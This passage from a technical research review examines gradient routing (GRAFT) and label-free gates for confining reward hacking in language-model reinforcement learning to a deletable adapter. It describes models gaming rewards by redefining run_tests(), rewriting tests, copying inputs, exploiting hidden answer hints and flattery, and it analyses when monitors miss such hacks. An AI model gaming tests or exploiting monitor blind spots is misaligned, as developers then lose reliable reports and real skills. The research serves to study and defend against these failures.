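| Qwen3-32B on fixed examples | no | possible, but probably not sufficient | possible |

**Preempted exploration** gives the example of a group of 16 answers in which one is a successful undetected hack and the other 15 are failures. The hack's advantage is 3.87. If eight of the failures were instead flagged hacks with reward 1, the undetected hack's advantage would be only 1.76, the same as each flagged hack's, and the policy would move mostly towards the flagged kind. Once every answer in the group earns full reward, the undetected hack has no advantage. Penalizing flagged hacks has the opposite effect, because the undetected hack then earns more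 reward than the other hacks.

This explanation fits the main experiment well, but it depends on the monitor detecting a hack that the policy finds easily and that earns as much reward as the others. It also can't explain the supervised test, where the examples were fixed in advance.

**Inoculation** works by shrinking the retain adapter's updates. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer is a hack. The update that makes this token more likely is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the forget adapter has raised $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the update is one-ninth as large, and the retain adapter learns correspondingly less from that answer.

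In supervised training, where the number of hacks is fixed, this reduces the total push towards the hack. In reinforcement learning, the model would also write the hack nine times as often, and the total push would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at both $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$. By this simple calculation, inoculation helps in reinforcement learning only if the forget adapter makes the hack almost certain, as at $p = 0.99$, where $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01.

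In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation without routing. They trained one adapter only on examples of an unwanted trait, froze it, and attached it while a second adapter learned from data that showed both a wanted and an unwanted trait. Then they removed the first adapter. In one of nine set-ups, the second adapter learned from dangerous advice on extreme sports, written in French. The aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without the broader misbehaviour that such data can cause. The frozen adapter suppressed the misbehaviour more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to answer in French to about the same extent with both methods.

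The method also worked for behaviour that a prompt couldn't produce, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know. On average across the nine set-ups, the frozen adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also suppressed some of the wanted ones. A version with a learned gate, which could weaken the frozen adapter depending on the input, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. These averages are very uncertain. All the experiments used supervised training.

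So inoculation alone can do a lot when the data are fixed. But in the Qwen3-32B test, which had only one run of each method, GRAFT did better than a frozen adapter of this kind. This suggests that inoculation isn't the whole explanation. GRAFT's forget adapter also keeps learning throughout training, which could be important in reinforcement learning because a frozen adapter can't adjust when a new hack emerges.

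With **absorption**, an undetected hack would strengthen the hacking features already in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. This would help even if undetected hacks were common and the combined model predicted them poorly. In exploratory runs on toy tasks, Ward and colleagues looked for the gradient pattern that Shilov and colleagues had found in pretraining, but the size of the gradients didn't clearly distinguish the two adapters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

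## How can the separation fail during reinforcement learning?

The separation can fail in two ways. Hacking can remain after engineers delete the forget adapter, or the deletion can remove the skill that training was meant to teach. Both have happened in small experiments. A monitor helps prevent the first failure because reward alone does not indicate which module should hold the hacks.

### What a gate can learn from reward

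Suppose a learned gate sends prompt $x$ to the forget module with probability $g(x)$ and to the retain module otherwise. Let $Q_F(x)$ and $Q_R(x)$ be the average rewards that the two modules earn on this prompt. If the gate computes $g$ from a score $z$ with the usual sigmoid function, the expected reward $J$ changes with that score as follows:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = g(1-g)\,(Q_F - Q_R).$$

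If hacking and solving the problem honestly both earn a reward of 1, the gradient is zero when the forget module always hacks and the retain module always solves the problem honestly. It is also zero when each module hacks half of the time, so training on this reward doesn't push the modules towards separating the two behaviours.

Unequal rewards don't produce the right division either. If the hack always works but honest attempts succeed only 40% of the time, hacking earns 0.6 more reward on average, and training sends every prompt to the module that hacks. The retain module then gets no data. A gate could learn something useful if some prompts didn't allow hacks, because honest attempts would earn more on those. But in the main experiment with the arithmetic game, every prompt allowed hacks.

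Research on options tests part of this argument. An option is a sub-policy with a rule for when it hands back control, and the option-critic algorithm learns both from reward. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studies option-critic in a grid of four rooms where the agent has to reach a doorway. The agent reached the doorway much faster when it had more options. In one version of the task, the expected number of steps fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight.

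However, the individual options didn't improve. In about 60% of grid cells, a typical option had settled on an action that no optimal policy would take, regardless of the number of options. With more options, the chance that all of them were wrong in the same cell fell from 59% to 4%, so the extra options served as backups but didn't specialize.

The learned rule for handing back control added nothing either. It lets an option continue only if that option is worth more than the best available option, which is impossible when both values come from the same estimates. When Liu and Jing forced a new choice of option after every step, the results were nearly the same (963.2 steps with one option and 122.5 with eight).

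The options failed because they barely explored. In a version with a reward only at the goal, Liu and Jing added random actions halfway through training, and a single option then needed 55 steps instead of 307. Eight options with the same change needed 60, so the extra options didn't help once one could do the whole task. This is a limited test of the argument, since a task with one goal gives the options little to specialise in.

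Option-critic has also collapsed in more obvious ways. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), options often shrink to a single step, or one option runs in every episode. The usual remedy is a penalty for switching options, which makes them last longer but doesn't specify what they should do.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best counterexample in *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained four small adapters and a router by reinforcement learning on simulated household tasks. The router picks one adapter for each step, based on the goal, the current observation and the last five steps. Nobody defined roles for the adapters, but they came to specialise in exploring, handling objects, navigating and recovering from errors. The router's phases matched human labels on 87% of steps. The success rate was 93.8%, compared with 88.3% for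 a single shared adapter.

Reinforcement learning can produce a meaningful division, but reward alone was not enough. Yang and colleagues added a balancing loss, a diversity loss that keeps the adapters' behaviour different, and a penalty for switching between adapters. The router collapsed without the balancing loss, and the adapters collapsed without the diversity loss.

The division also helped the agent earn reward, since opening a fridge and searching a room require different actions. But hacks and honest solutions can start from the same prompt and history and earn the same reward. The balancing loss would also be a problem because it pushes the model to use all modules equally, and a module for rare hacks should be used far less than the others.

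Separating hacks therefore requires information that the reward doesn't contain. GRAFT gets it from a monitor that reads the finished answer. Without the monitor's labels, about 22% of answers from the same two-adapter setup still contained hacks after the deletion. Another possible source is the gradients that an answer produces inside the model, which *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses to detect hacks.

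### When the policy only hacks

A correct gate can't help if there is no honest behaviour to route. This happened in a harder version of the sorting task, where the hack is to copy the list without sorting it.

If the task reward and the hack reward are simply added, as they are in the task about objects, a small model that is still learning to sort would earn more by copying its input than by trying to sort it. For the list 8 2 5 9 1, the correct answer is 1 2 5 8 9. The task reward is the share of numbers in the right position, so a copy earns 0.4 for getting two of five right. The hack reward is the output's overlap with the input minus the overlap a correct answer would have, so a copy earns another 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Its total is 1.0, the same as for a correct answer, while an honest attempt with one mistake, such as 1 2 5 9 8, earns 0.8.

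In the standard version, half of the prompts don't reward copying. Those prompts include a sentence about the output format that the others lack, so the model can learn to sort on them and copy on the rest. When Ward and colleagues removed that sentence, the only remaining clue was that the largest number came first in lists where copying wasn't rewarded. The model didn't use this clue and copied on every prompt, so it never learned to sort.

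GRAFT couldn't fix this because it leaves the reward unchanged. If every answer in a group is a copy, they all earn the same reward, so their advantages are zero and neither adapter learns. Reward penalties did slightly better, since they made sorting earn more than copying whenever the monitor could detect the copy. Ward and colleagues note that a monitor good enough to remove all reward for copying would solve the problem. Without such a monitor, something else has to keep the policy producing honest solutions.

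In such a case, the deployment configuration may look safe because deleting the forget adapter can still remove the hack, but the remaining model hasn't learned the skill.

### What the retain adapter can do alone

The forget adapter can also learn honest skills, because unflagged answers update both adapters. When engineers delete the adapter to remove the hacks, they delete those skills too. Suppose the two adapters together raise the solve rate from 60% to 80%, and each contributes half of the increase in log-odds. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave a solve rate of about 71%.

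Ward and colleagues list this as a possible reason why GRAFT often learns less of the target task than a penalty does. It is also consistent with the drop in performance on less familiar coding prompts after the deletion. However, performance on prompts in the two-file format rose slightly, perhaps because the combined model hacked so often.

Anchor updates are supposed to limit this loss by training the retain adapter alone. The effect of removing them varied widely by task. In two of the six toy environments, performance on the target task fell to near zero, and in a third it fell below the starting model's. In the arithmetic game, removing them made little difference.

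| Arithmetic game | Runs | Task performance | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT | 8 | 79.2% | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 3 | 77.8% | 0.4% |

In the toy environments, too, the average hack rate after the deletion was about as low without anchors as with them. But a low hack rate isn't very reassuring where task performance was near zero, since a model that can't produce sensible answers may not produce sensible hacks either.

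Sharing a skill equally can't explain a fall below the starting model, because half of an improvement is still an improvement. The retain adapter must have become harmful by itself. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let $r$ and $f$ be the adapters' contributions to the log-odds of a hack on prompts where hacking doesn't pay. Their sum should stay at 0. Suppose a batch of flagged hacks from other prompts raises $f$ by 2, and the next unflagged batch corrects the error by lowering both contributions by 1. After one round $f = 1$ and $r = -1$, and after $n$ rounds

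$$f = n, \qquad r = -n, \qquad r + f = 0.$$

The combined model behaves correctly throughout, while the retain adapter alone drifts further and further from correct behavior. Training on the combined model's answers can't correct the drift, because those answers depend only on the sum of the adapters. An anchor update runs the retain adapter by itself and pulls $r$ back towards 0.

This could explain the difference between the tasks, though nobody has tested it. Training on the toy prompts lasted 500 to 2,000 steps, and half of those prompts didn't allow hacks, so they would have produced these corrections. Training on the arithmetic game lasted 200 steps, and every prompt allowed hacks. Ward and colleagues also suspect that anchors would become critical in the arithmetic game with longer training.

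Anchors also carry a risk because the retain adapter runs alone on them. If an anchor task rewards an undetected hack, the adapter learns that hack directly. In reinforcement learning, the hack can then become more common and receive more reinforcement. A fixed data set doesn't have this feedback loop, which is probably why a few hacks among the anchor examples did no visible harm to the 32-billion-parameter model. For reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks as anchors if developers can verify that these are free of hacks.

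### When the monitor misses the common hack

Hacking survived the deletion most clearly in the addition task. The monitor for that task normally detects answers with "indeed" and misses those that use only the other three rewarded words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable answers, the GRAFT-trained model hacked in about 60% of cases. The same swap did little harm in the tasks about cities and a boss or student.

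Ward and colleagues explain that a substantial share of the hacks in those two tasks was still detectable. The hack rates before reinforcement learning support this.

| | Detectable share of hacks, normal monitor | Detectable share, swapped monitor | Hacking with GRAFT after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 81% | 19% | about 60% |
| Cities | 59% | 41% | mostly close to zero |
| Boss or student | 33% | 67% | mostly close to zero |

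However, GRAFT worked in the task about objects, where only 20% of the initial hacks were detectable with the normal monitor, so the initial share can't be the whole explanation. The share later in training may matter more. Ward and colleagues had tuned all six tasks so that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a high rate of detectable hacks. In the addition task, the swap reversed this, and the hack the policy found most easily became the one the monitor missed.

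#### How much hacking should remain?

A rough calculation gives a baseline for such results. Suppose the monitor flags a share $q$ of all hacks, and both adapters learn equally from every hack it misses. With GRAFT's weights of 0 and 2 for flagged answers, the retain adapter learns in proportion to $1-q$ and the forget adapter in proportion to $(1-q) + 2q = 1+q$. The retain adapter's part of the total is therefore

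$$\frac{1-q}{(1-q)+(1+q)} = \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

Suppose also that the model hacks in 3% of answers before training and in 97% with both adapters, and that the adapters' contributions add up in log-odds. Deleting the forget adapter then has the following effect.

| Hacks that the monitor flags | Retain adapter's part of the shift | Hack rate after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
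| 25% | 37.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 45% | 41% |

For the swapped addition task, with $q = 0.19$ and an initial hack rate of 14.7%, the same calculation gives 59%, close to the observed 60%. The match is partly luck, because $q$ changes during training and the combined model's hack rate is an assumption. But it suggests that the retain adapter learned roughly as much from the missed hacks as it would have without absorption.

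#### Lower recall

Ward and colleagues also lowered the monitor's recall, the share of detectable hacks that it flags, from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%, choosing the misses at random. The monitor still could not detect the hacks in its blind spot. GRAFT left less hacking than a reward penalty at every recall level, and it often reduced hacking considerably even at 10%. In many cases it also learned less of the target task.

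Penalties fail at low recall because the average penalty for a hack becomes smaller than its bonus. The penalty in this test was 2, so with recall $p$ a detectable hack loses $2p$ in reward on average. Flattery can earn up to 0.9 in the task about a boss or student, so the full bonus exceeds the average penalty whenever recall is below 45%. For words like "indeed", which can earn up to 0.3, the limit is 15%. Under GRAFT, lower recall only sends more of the learning to the retain adapter and doesn't increase the combined model's net reward from hacking.

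The result at 10% recall isn't evidence of absorption, though, because in the calculation above the hack rate falls from 97% to 41% even when the adapters learn equally from every missed hack. The anchor updates, which penalised flagged hacks, may also have helped. The misses were random, which is the easy case.

### Adapters that learn the same thing

The adapters' design partly determines how equally they learn from unflagged answers. Ward and colleagues first tried LoRA adapters, which add a low-rank update to an existing weight matrix, and found that they separated the behaviours less well than small feed-forward networks did.

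The extreme case shows the problem. Let the two adapters be full matrices $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_F$ that modify the same weight matrix $W$, so that the layer computes

$$h = (W + \Delta_R + \Delta_F)\,x.$$

Write $\delta = \partial L / \partial h$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_R} = \delta x^\top = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_F}.$$

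The two adapters receive equal gradients on every unflagged answer, whatever they have already learned, so only flagged answers and anchor updates can make them differ. Even if the forget adapter has already learned many hacking features, it receives only half of the update from a missed hack. The equal split assumed in the calculation above is therefore exact here, and absorption is impossible.

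Real LoRA adapters write each update as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta_i = B_i A_i$, where $i$ stands for $R$ or $F$. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_i} = \delta\,(A_i x)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} = B_i^\top \delta\, x^\top.$$

The two adapters can change differently during training because each has its own $A_i$ and $B_i$. But if $B_i = 0$ at the start, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the adapter's weight update $B_iA_i$ by $-\eta\,\delta x^\top A_i^\top A_i$. If the rank is high and the entries of $A_i$ are random, $A_i^\top A_i$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so both adapters change in nearly the same way. At low rank, each $A_i$ preserves a different part of the input, so the changes are less similar. Ward and colleagues expect that this weaker similarity still builds up over training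 and makes the adapters alike.

Separate feed-forward branches avoid the identity. Each adapter first computes its own hidden values $u_i(x)$, using a nonlinear function, and then multiplies them by an output matrix $D_i$:

$$h = \text{MLP}(x) + D_R\,u_R(x) + D_F\,u_F(x), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_i} = \delta\,u_i(x)^\top.$$

An adapter whose hidden values respond strongly to a hack gets a larger update from it. Suppose the forget adapter has one hidden unit with a value of 3 on an undetected hack, and the retain adapter has one with a value of 0.1. The gradient for the forget adapter's output weights is 30 times as large, and the resulting change in its output is 900 times as large because the hidden value also multiplies the weight change. Absorption could work this way, but the design doesn't guarantee it, since two adapters with similar hidden values would receive similar updates.

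If absorption were strong, undetected hacks should produce larger gradients in the forget adapter than in the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in exploratory runs on toy tasks. This counts against strong absorption in those runs, but it isn't decisive, because an answer that contains a hack also contains ordinary words and formatting, and we can't tell from the size of a gradient which of these the retain adapter is learning.

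Adding a learned router wouldn't necessarily keep LoRA adapters distinct. In *ReMix* (2026), routers that mix several LoRA adapters gave nearly all the weight to a few of them, and the imbalance grew during fine-tuning. In Yang and colleagues' method, only the selected LoRA adapter runs and learns, so the adapters don't have identical gradients. GRAFT can't do this because it needs both adapters to run on answers the monitor may have misjudged.

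### Starved, negligible and redundant adapters

Most of these failures resemble the ways experts fail in mixture-of-experts models. The consequences differ with gradient routing because engineers delete one of the two adapters.

| Failure | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The policy only hacks | starved expert: the retain adapter gets no honest answers | the policy causes the shortage, not the gate |
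| The forget adapter holds honest skills | negligible expert: the retain adapter contributes too little | engineers delete the adapter that does the work |
| The retain adapter cancels out the forget adapter | none | its output is large, but wrong without the other adapter |
| Both adapters can hack | redundant experts | the duplicate makes the deletion fail |

A bias or balancing loss can send tokens back to an expert that receives too few. In the harder sorting task, forcing more data into the retain adapter would have trained it on hacks, because there were no honest answers to send. A forget adapter that receives little data may be working properly if the model rarely hacks.

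Load figures don't reveal weak experts, so *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) recommends tracking the size of each expert's activations and weights. Jin and colleagues found collapsed layers in released models too, including Qwen3.5 and MiMo-v2.5-pro. Tracking activations could also reveal a retain adapter that contributes almost nothing, but not one that has drifted to cancel the forget adapter, because that retain adapter's activations might be large.

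The two settings differ most in the effect of redundancy. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, an engineer can delete a duplicate expert without losing anything. In gradient routing, deleting the module is meant to remove the reward hack, so if the rest of the model has also learned the hack, it survives the deletion.

When experts are nearly identical, competition between them can also leave some unused. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model whose developers expanded 20 experts to 460 by copying them with small changes. The router couldn't distinguish between the copies, and within a few hundred steps the number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168. Choosing experts partly at random early in training prevented this. Similar adapters in GRAFT don't compete this way because both always run, so both keep learning the hack.

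Running each adapter alone can distinguish these cases if someone can recognise the hacks. If the model hacks with either adapter alone, the adapters are redundant. If it solves the task only with the forget adapter, the skill is in the wrong adapter. Ward and colleagues ran this check in the arithmetic game, and by the end of training the model hacked with the forget adapter but not with the retain adapter.

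## Can a gate find reward hacks without labels?

So far, label-free gates have been too inaccurate to keep hacks in a separate module, and the most promising score hasn't been tried as a gate. GRAFT's monitor works only if developers can already recognise at least one common hack. A label-free gate would be useful for hacks that nobody has anticipated, because it doesn't require labelling which of the model's answers in training are hacks.

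The most direct attempt is vGROUT, a small 2026 project that Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work. It applied gradient routing to Qwen3-4B on Wong and colleagues' coding task, where an answer can redefine `run_tests()`. Without countermeasures, reinforcement learning raises the model's hacking rate on this task from about 0.09% of answers to about 79%.

### A direction from 20 pairs of solutions

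vGROUT's developer began with about 20 pairs of solutions, each with one hack and one clean solution to the same problem. The model reads both, and the developer records its hidden states, $h^{\text{hack}}$ and $h^{\text{clean}}$. The hacking direction is the average difference over the $n$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{\text{hack}} - h_i^{\text{clean}}\big).$$

A new answer with hidden state $h$ gets the score $v \cdot h$. The gate sends answers with high scores to the forget adapter.

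Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. In the first pair, the hack gives (3, 1) and the clean solution gives (1, 1). In the second pair, they give (2, 4) and (0, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), so their average, $v$, is (2, 0.5). A new answer with the hidden state (3, 2) scores 7, and one with (0, 2) scores 1. The 0.5 comes from an accidental difference within the second pair. Accidental differences average out over many pairs, but consistent ones do not. If every hack in the pairs were shorter than its clean counterpart, $v$ would partly measure length.

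The same calculation works at other points in the network, such as an adapter's output. It also works with the gradients each solution produces, which are closest to what the gate is supposed to sort.

### Vampires and werewolves

The first results looked excellent. The table shows how often the model hacked after the developer removed the forget adapter.

| Direction used by the gate | Hack rate |
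|---|---|
| Hacks versus clean solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |
| No routing | 32.3% |

The second direction was a placebo, made in the same way from texts unrelated to code. It worked as well as the real one, so the gate can't have depended on detecting hacks.

The cause was a shortcut that cut a training run from over 40 hours to about 5. For the first 30 steps, the developer had added four ready-made hacks to each batch, alongside about 28 answers that the model wrote itself. The model hardly ever hacked by itself early in training, so almost all the hacks were injected, and a gate could separate hacks from other answers by detecting whether the model had written them.

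The injected answers did differ in style. In *vgrout leetcode teacher demos*, the published collection of these answers, one solution to the n-queens puzzle just returns 0, and its comments call it a placeholder. It fails the real tests but earns the full reward of 3.5. The project's model card, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, calls the injected answers off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's own.

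Let $a$ be the average hidden state of the injected answers and $b$ that of the model's own. The average gap between their scores is $v \cdot (a-b)$, so any direction $v$ that overlaps enough with $a-b$ can separate them. A random direction rarely does, because its cosine similarity with $a-b$ is typically about 0.02 in 2,560 dimensions, the size of Qwen3-4B's hidden states. Directions made from real text are more likely to overlap because they lie where the model's hidden states vary most.

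This split was degenerate because it followed an irrelevant feature that happened to coincide with hacking. It would have been useless in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model writes all the answers. Injecting an equal number of clean solutions from the same source would have removed most of the coincidence.

The evaluations used only 32 prompts. A hack rate of 9.4% is three hacks, and zero hacks in 32 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. So the difference between the placebo and the random direction could be due to chance, but the difference between the placebo and no routing is too large to be explained by chance.

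### Precision and recall

The developer then tested the directions as classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hacks, and recall is the share of hacks that the gate flags. The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number between 0 and 1. The F-0.5 score gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

Suppose 10 of 100 answers are hacks. One gate flags 8 answers, 6 of them hacks, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Another flags 20 answers, including all 10 hacks, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.67 for both gates. The F-0.5 score, which gives precision more weight, is 0.71 for the first gate and 0.56 for the second.

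Favouring precision makes sense because the two errors have different consequences. A missed hack updates both adapters, but absorption might still keep most of it out of the retain adapter. An honest answer flagged by mistake updates only the forget adapter, so whatever the model learns from it is lost when that adapter is deleted. This argument is plausible, but the tests of GRAFT with weaker monitors lowered only recall, so they did not test the effect of lower precision.

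Low precision does more harm when hacks are common. A gate with a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8 (an F-0.5 score of 0.44) wrongly flags about 6% of honest answers if 5% of all answers are hacks, which may be tolerable. If 40% are hacks, the same gate wrongly flags 80% of honest answers, and the retain adapter learns from only the remaining 20%.

### Scores on the model's own answers

For a fair test, the developer ran the training without injected hacks and saved the first checkpoint that produced both hacks and correct solutions. The directions came from handwritten pairs or from pairs that the model wrote. Each direction was a t-statistic instead of a plain average difference, so features on which the pairs agree got more weight. The table shows F-0.5 scores on held-out answers. The last column is for a direction fitted to answers with true labels.

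| Where the gate reads | Handwritten pairs | Model's own pairs | Vampires versus werewolves | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No label-free direction scored above 0.5, even though the developer had tried several kinds of pairs and kept the best. For gradients, the placebo scored higher than the handwritten pairs and close to the model's own pairs. At the adapter's output, a label-free direction scored higher than the one fitted to true labels, which suggests that small differences in this table mean little.

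The F-0.5 score alone doesn't rule out a useful gate. A score of 0.45 could come from a gate that flags every hack but has a precision of 0.40, or from one that flags only 14% of hacks but never flags an honest answer. The second gate might be good enough for gradient routing. But full training runs confirmed that these directions didn't work as gates in this environment.

Labels make a large difference. Wong and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states) on answers from the original model and three models that had learned to hack. The labels came from the environment's own checks. In early experiments, penalising answers that such a probe flagged kept the hack rate at 0%, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training.

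#### A direction made without any code

*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a label-free direction, built from 60 pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether they expressed the idea of taking a shortcut. In two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the average score along this direction rose as the models learned to rewrite their tests. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked the hacking less closely. The shortcut direction also hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the directions found before and after training.

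Wu and Tang used the score to reduce rewards. For each answer they computed $z$, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeded the group's average. If $z$ was positive, the reward $r$ became

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - 2\sigma(z)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The hack rate after training fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other. Both models also solved more problems.

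Even so, the score might not work as a gate. Since $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 for every positive $z$, any answer with an above-average score loses at least its entire reward. A correct, honest solution with $z = 1$ would get −1.6 instead of 3.5. Such a crude penalty can still discourage hacking if hacks score higher on average. But a gate with the same threshold would send roughly half of all answers to the forget adapter, whatever the hack rate.

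It is also unclear what the score measured. According to the method's description, it comes from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. Such a score can't be used to distinguish a hack from an honest answer to the same problem. Every run with this method used the shortcut direction, so a placebo would be a valuable check here too.

### Opposite starting points instead of a gate

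vGROUT's developer then removed the gate and let every answer update both adapters. Only their starting weights differed. The forget adapter started out oriented towards the hacking direction and the retain adapter away from it, an approach called contrastive initialisation. If absorption works, the forget adapter's head start should make it take up most of the hacking.

The starting weights came from a modified version of CorDA, which initializes LoRA adapters from the pretrained weights and the hidden states that sample data produce. With both adapters on, the trained model hacked in 52.9% of its answers. Resetting the forget adapter to its starting weights reduced this to 19.5%, and the model then solved 17.2% of the problems.

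However, a control with the two directions swapped ended up almost the same, with a hack rate of 22% and a solve rate of 15%. On 32 prompts, the difference in hack rates is less than one answer. The developer sees some effect of the direction here, but this is very weak evidence. Since the reset worked nearly as well with the directions swapped, most of the drop in hacking probably comes from discarding half of what the model learned.

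The log-odds calculation from the last section gives a similar figure. vGROUT's experiments normally start from a published checkpoint that had a hack rate of 6.6% in training. If two identical adapters raised this to 52.9%, removing one would lower it to 22%. With a starting rate of 1%, removing one would lower it to 10%, so the estimate is only rough. The comparison lacks a control in which two adapters start with ordinary weights and the developer resets one after training. The runs with other initialisations kept the whole adapter and trained for 40 steps instead of 30.

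There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that opposite signs help. For a LoRA adapter $BA$, one small step of gradient descent changes the product by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\delta x^\top A^\top A + B B^\top \delta x^\top\big).$$

Replacing $A$ with $-A$ leaves this unchanged, so two adapters that differ only in sign would at first learn nearly the same thing from every answer. To separate hacks from honest solutions, the adapters must start with components that differ in more than sign. Small feed-forward adapters like those in GRAFT don't have this symmetry, because their hidden units can respond strongly to $v$ and hardly at all to $-v$. vGROUT used only LoRA adapters.

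Longer training could cause other problems. In *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested PiSSA and MiLoRA, two related ways of initializing LoRA adapters from the pretrained weights. With both, reinforcement learning collapsed as the gradients exploded, although lowering the learning rate over time helped. Runs of 30 steps may be too short for such a collapse to appear.

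Starting from a checkpoint that already hacks also means that removing an adapter can't undo any hacking learned in the first ten steps, because the developer merged that learning into the model's frozen weights.

### Gradient fingerprints

A more accurate score may come from comparing the gradients of many answers with one another, instead of with a direction fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues do this in four steps:

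1. They choose the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before, and add a small LoRA adapter to each.
2. For every answer, they compute the gradient that would make the answer more likely, for the adapters' parameters only.
3. They compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. They sort the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of two centres. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then inspects the 16 answers closest to each centre and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

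The method therefore requires inspecting only 32 answers rather than labelling every answer. An answer's hacking score depends on how close its fingerprint is to each centre.

The hacks in these experiments were harder to detect than rewriting a test. In the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and the model could use it while writing plausible reasoning. To find the true labels, Wang and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong one. If this made the model's answer wrong, they counted the original answer as a hack.

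| Training step | F1, fingerprints | F1, clusters of hidden states | Honest answers in the "hacking" cluster | Hacks in the "honest" cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 34% | 18% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.5% | 53% |

On a coding task with a similar hint, F1 was about 0.8, compared with 0.1 for a language model that read the reasoning. The "hacking" cluster had a precision of about 0.91, but more than 40% of the answers in the "honest" cluster were also hacks. This balance of errors is better for a gate if precision matters more than recall. The precision is far higher than any that vGROUT's scores suggest, but the comparison is loose because the models and hacks were different.

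#### Why the clusters fail

By step 20 in the mathematics task, more than 90% of answers were hacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size. They consider the drop less important because developers would want to detect hacking earlier. But a forget adapter also has to work when hacks are rare, and k-means should have the same weakness then.

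Suppose answers differ in two features. Hacks average three units higher than honest answers on the first. The second is unrelated to hacking and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. K-means favours the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres. If a share $p$ of answers are hacks, separating them from the rest reduces this distance by $9p(1-p)$, while cutting the answers in half along the second feature reduces it by $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. With 30% hacks, the correct split reduces it by 1.89, so k-means favours that split. With 5% or 95% hacks, the reduction is only 0.43, so k-means favours splitting on the irrelevant feature.

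*Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure. A label-free method consistently divided the data into the same two groups, but these barely matched the true attacker labels, with an agreement of 0.049 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different starting points could also swap the two groups' roles. In gradient routing, such a swap would send the honest answers to the adapter due for deletion. The 32 inspected answers protect against a swap, but not against a split based on the wrong feature.

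#### A filter, not yet a gate

Wang and colleagues used fingerprints to filter training data, not as a gate. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers, kept the correct ones and used the fingerprints to remove suspected hacks. They then fine-tuned the model on the rest. In mathematics, this raised true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, while fine-tuning on a random selection of the correct answers gave 32.0%. A model trained without the hints reached 48.4%. On the coding task, filtering with fingerprints raised accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while random selection lowered it to 15.9%.

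Filtering once is easier than routing throughout training. The filter works on a fixed set of answers from one checkpoint, while a gate would have to find new clusters as the policy changes. In a logic task, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and detection got worse because k-means was still set to two clusters.

Computing the fingerprints could also be slow. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per answer. At that speed, scoring the 1,024 target answers in one round of GRAFT's main experiment would take about 48 hours without parallel processing. Training already computes gradients, but it normally sums them over many answers, and a fingerprint needs each answer's gradient separately.

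## What would each kind of gate do to a reward-hacking module?

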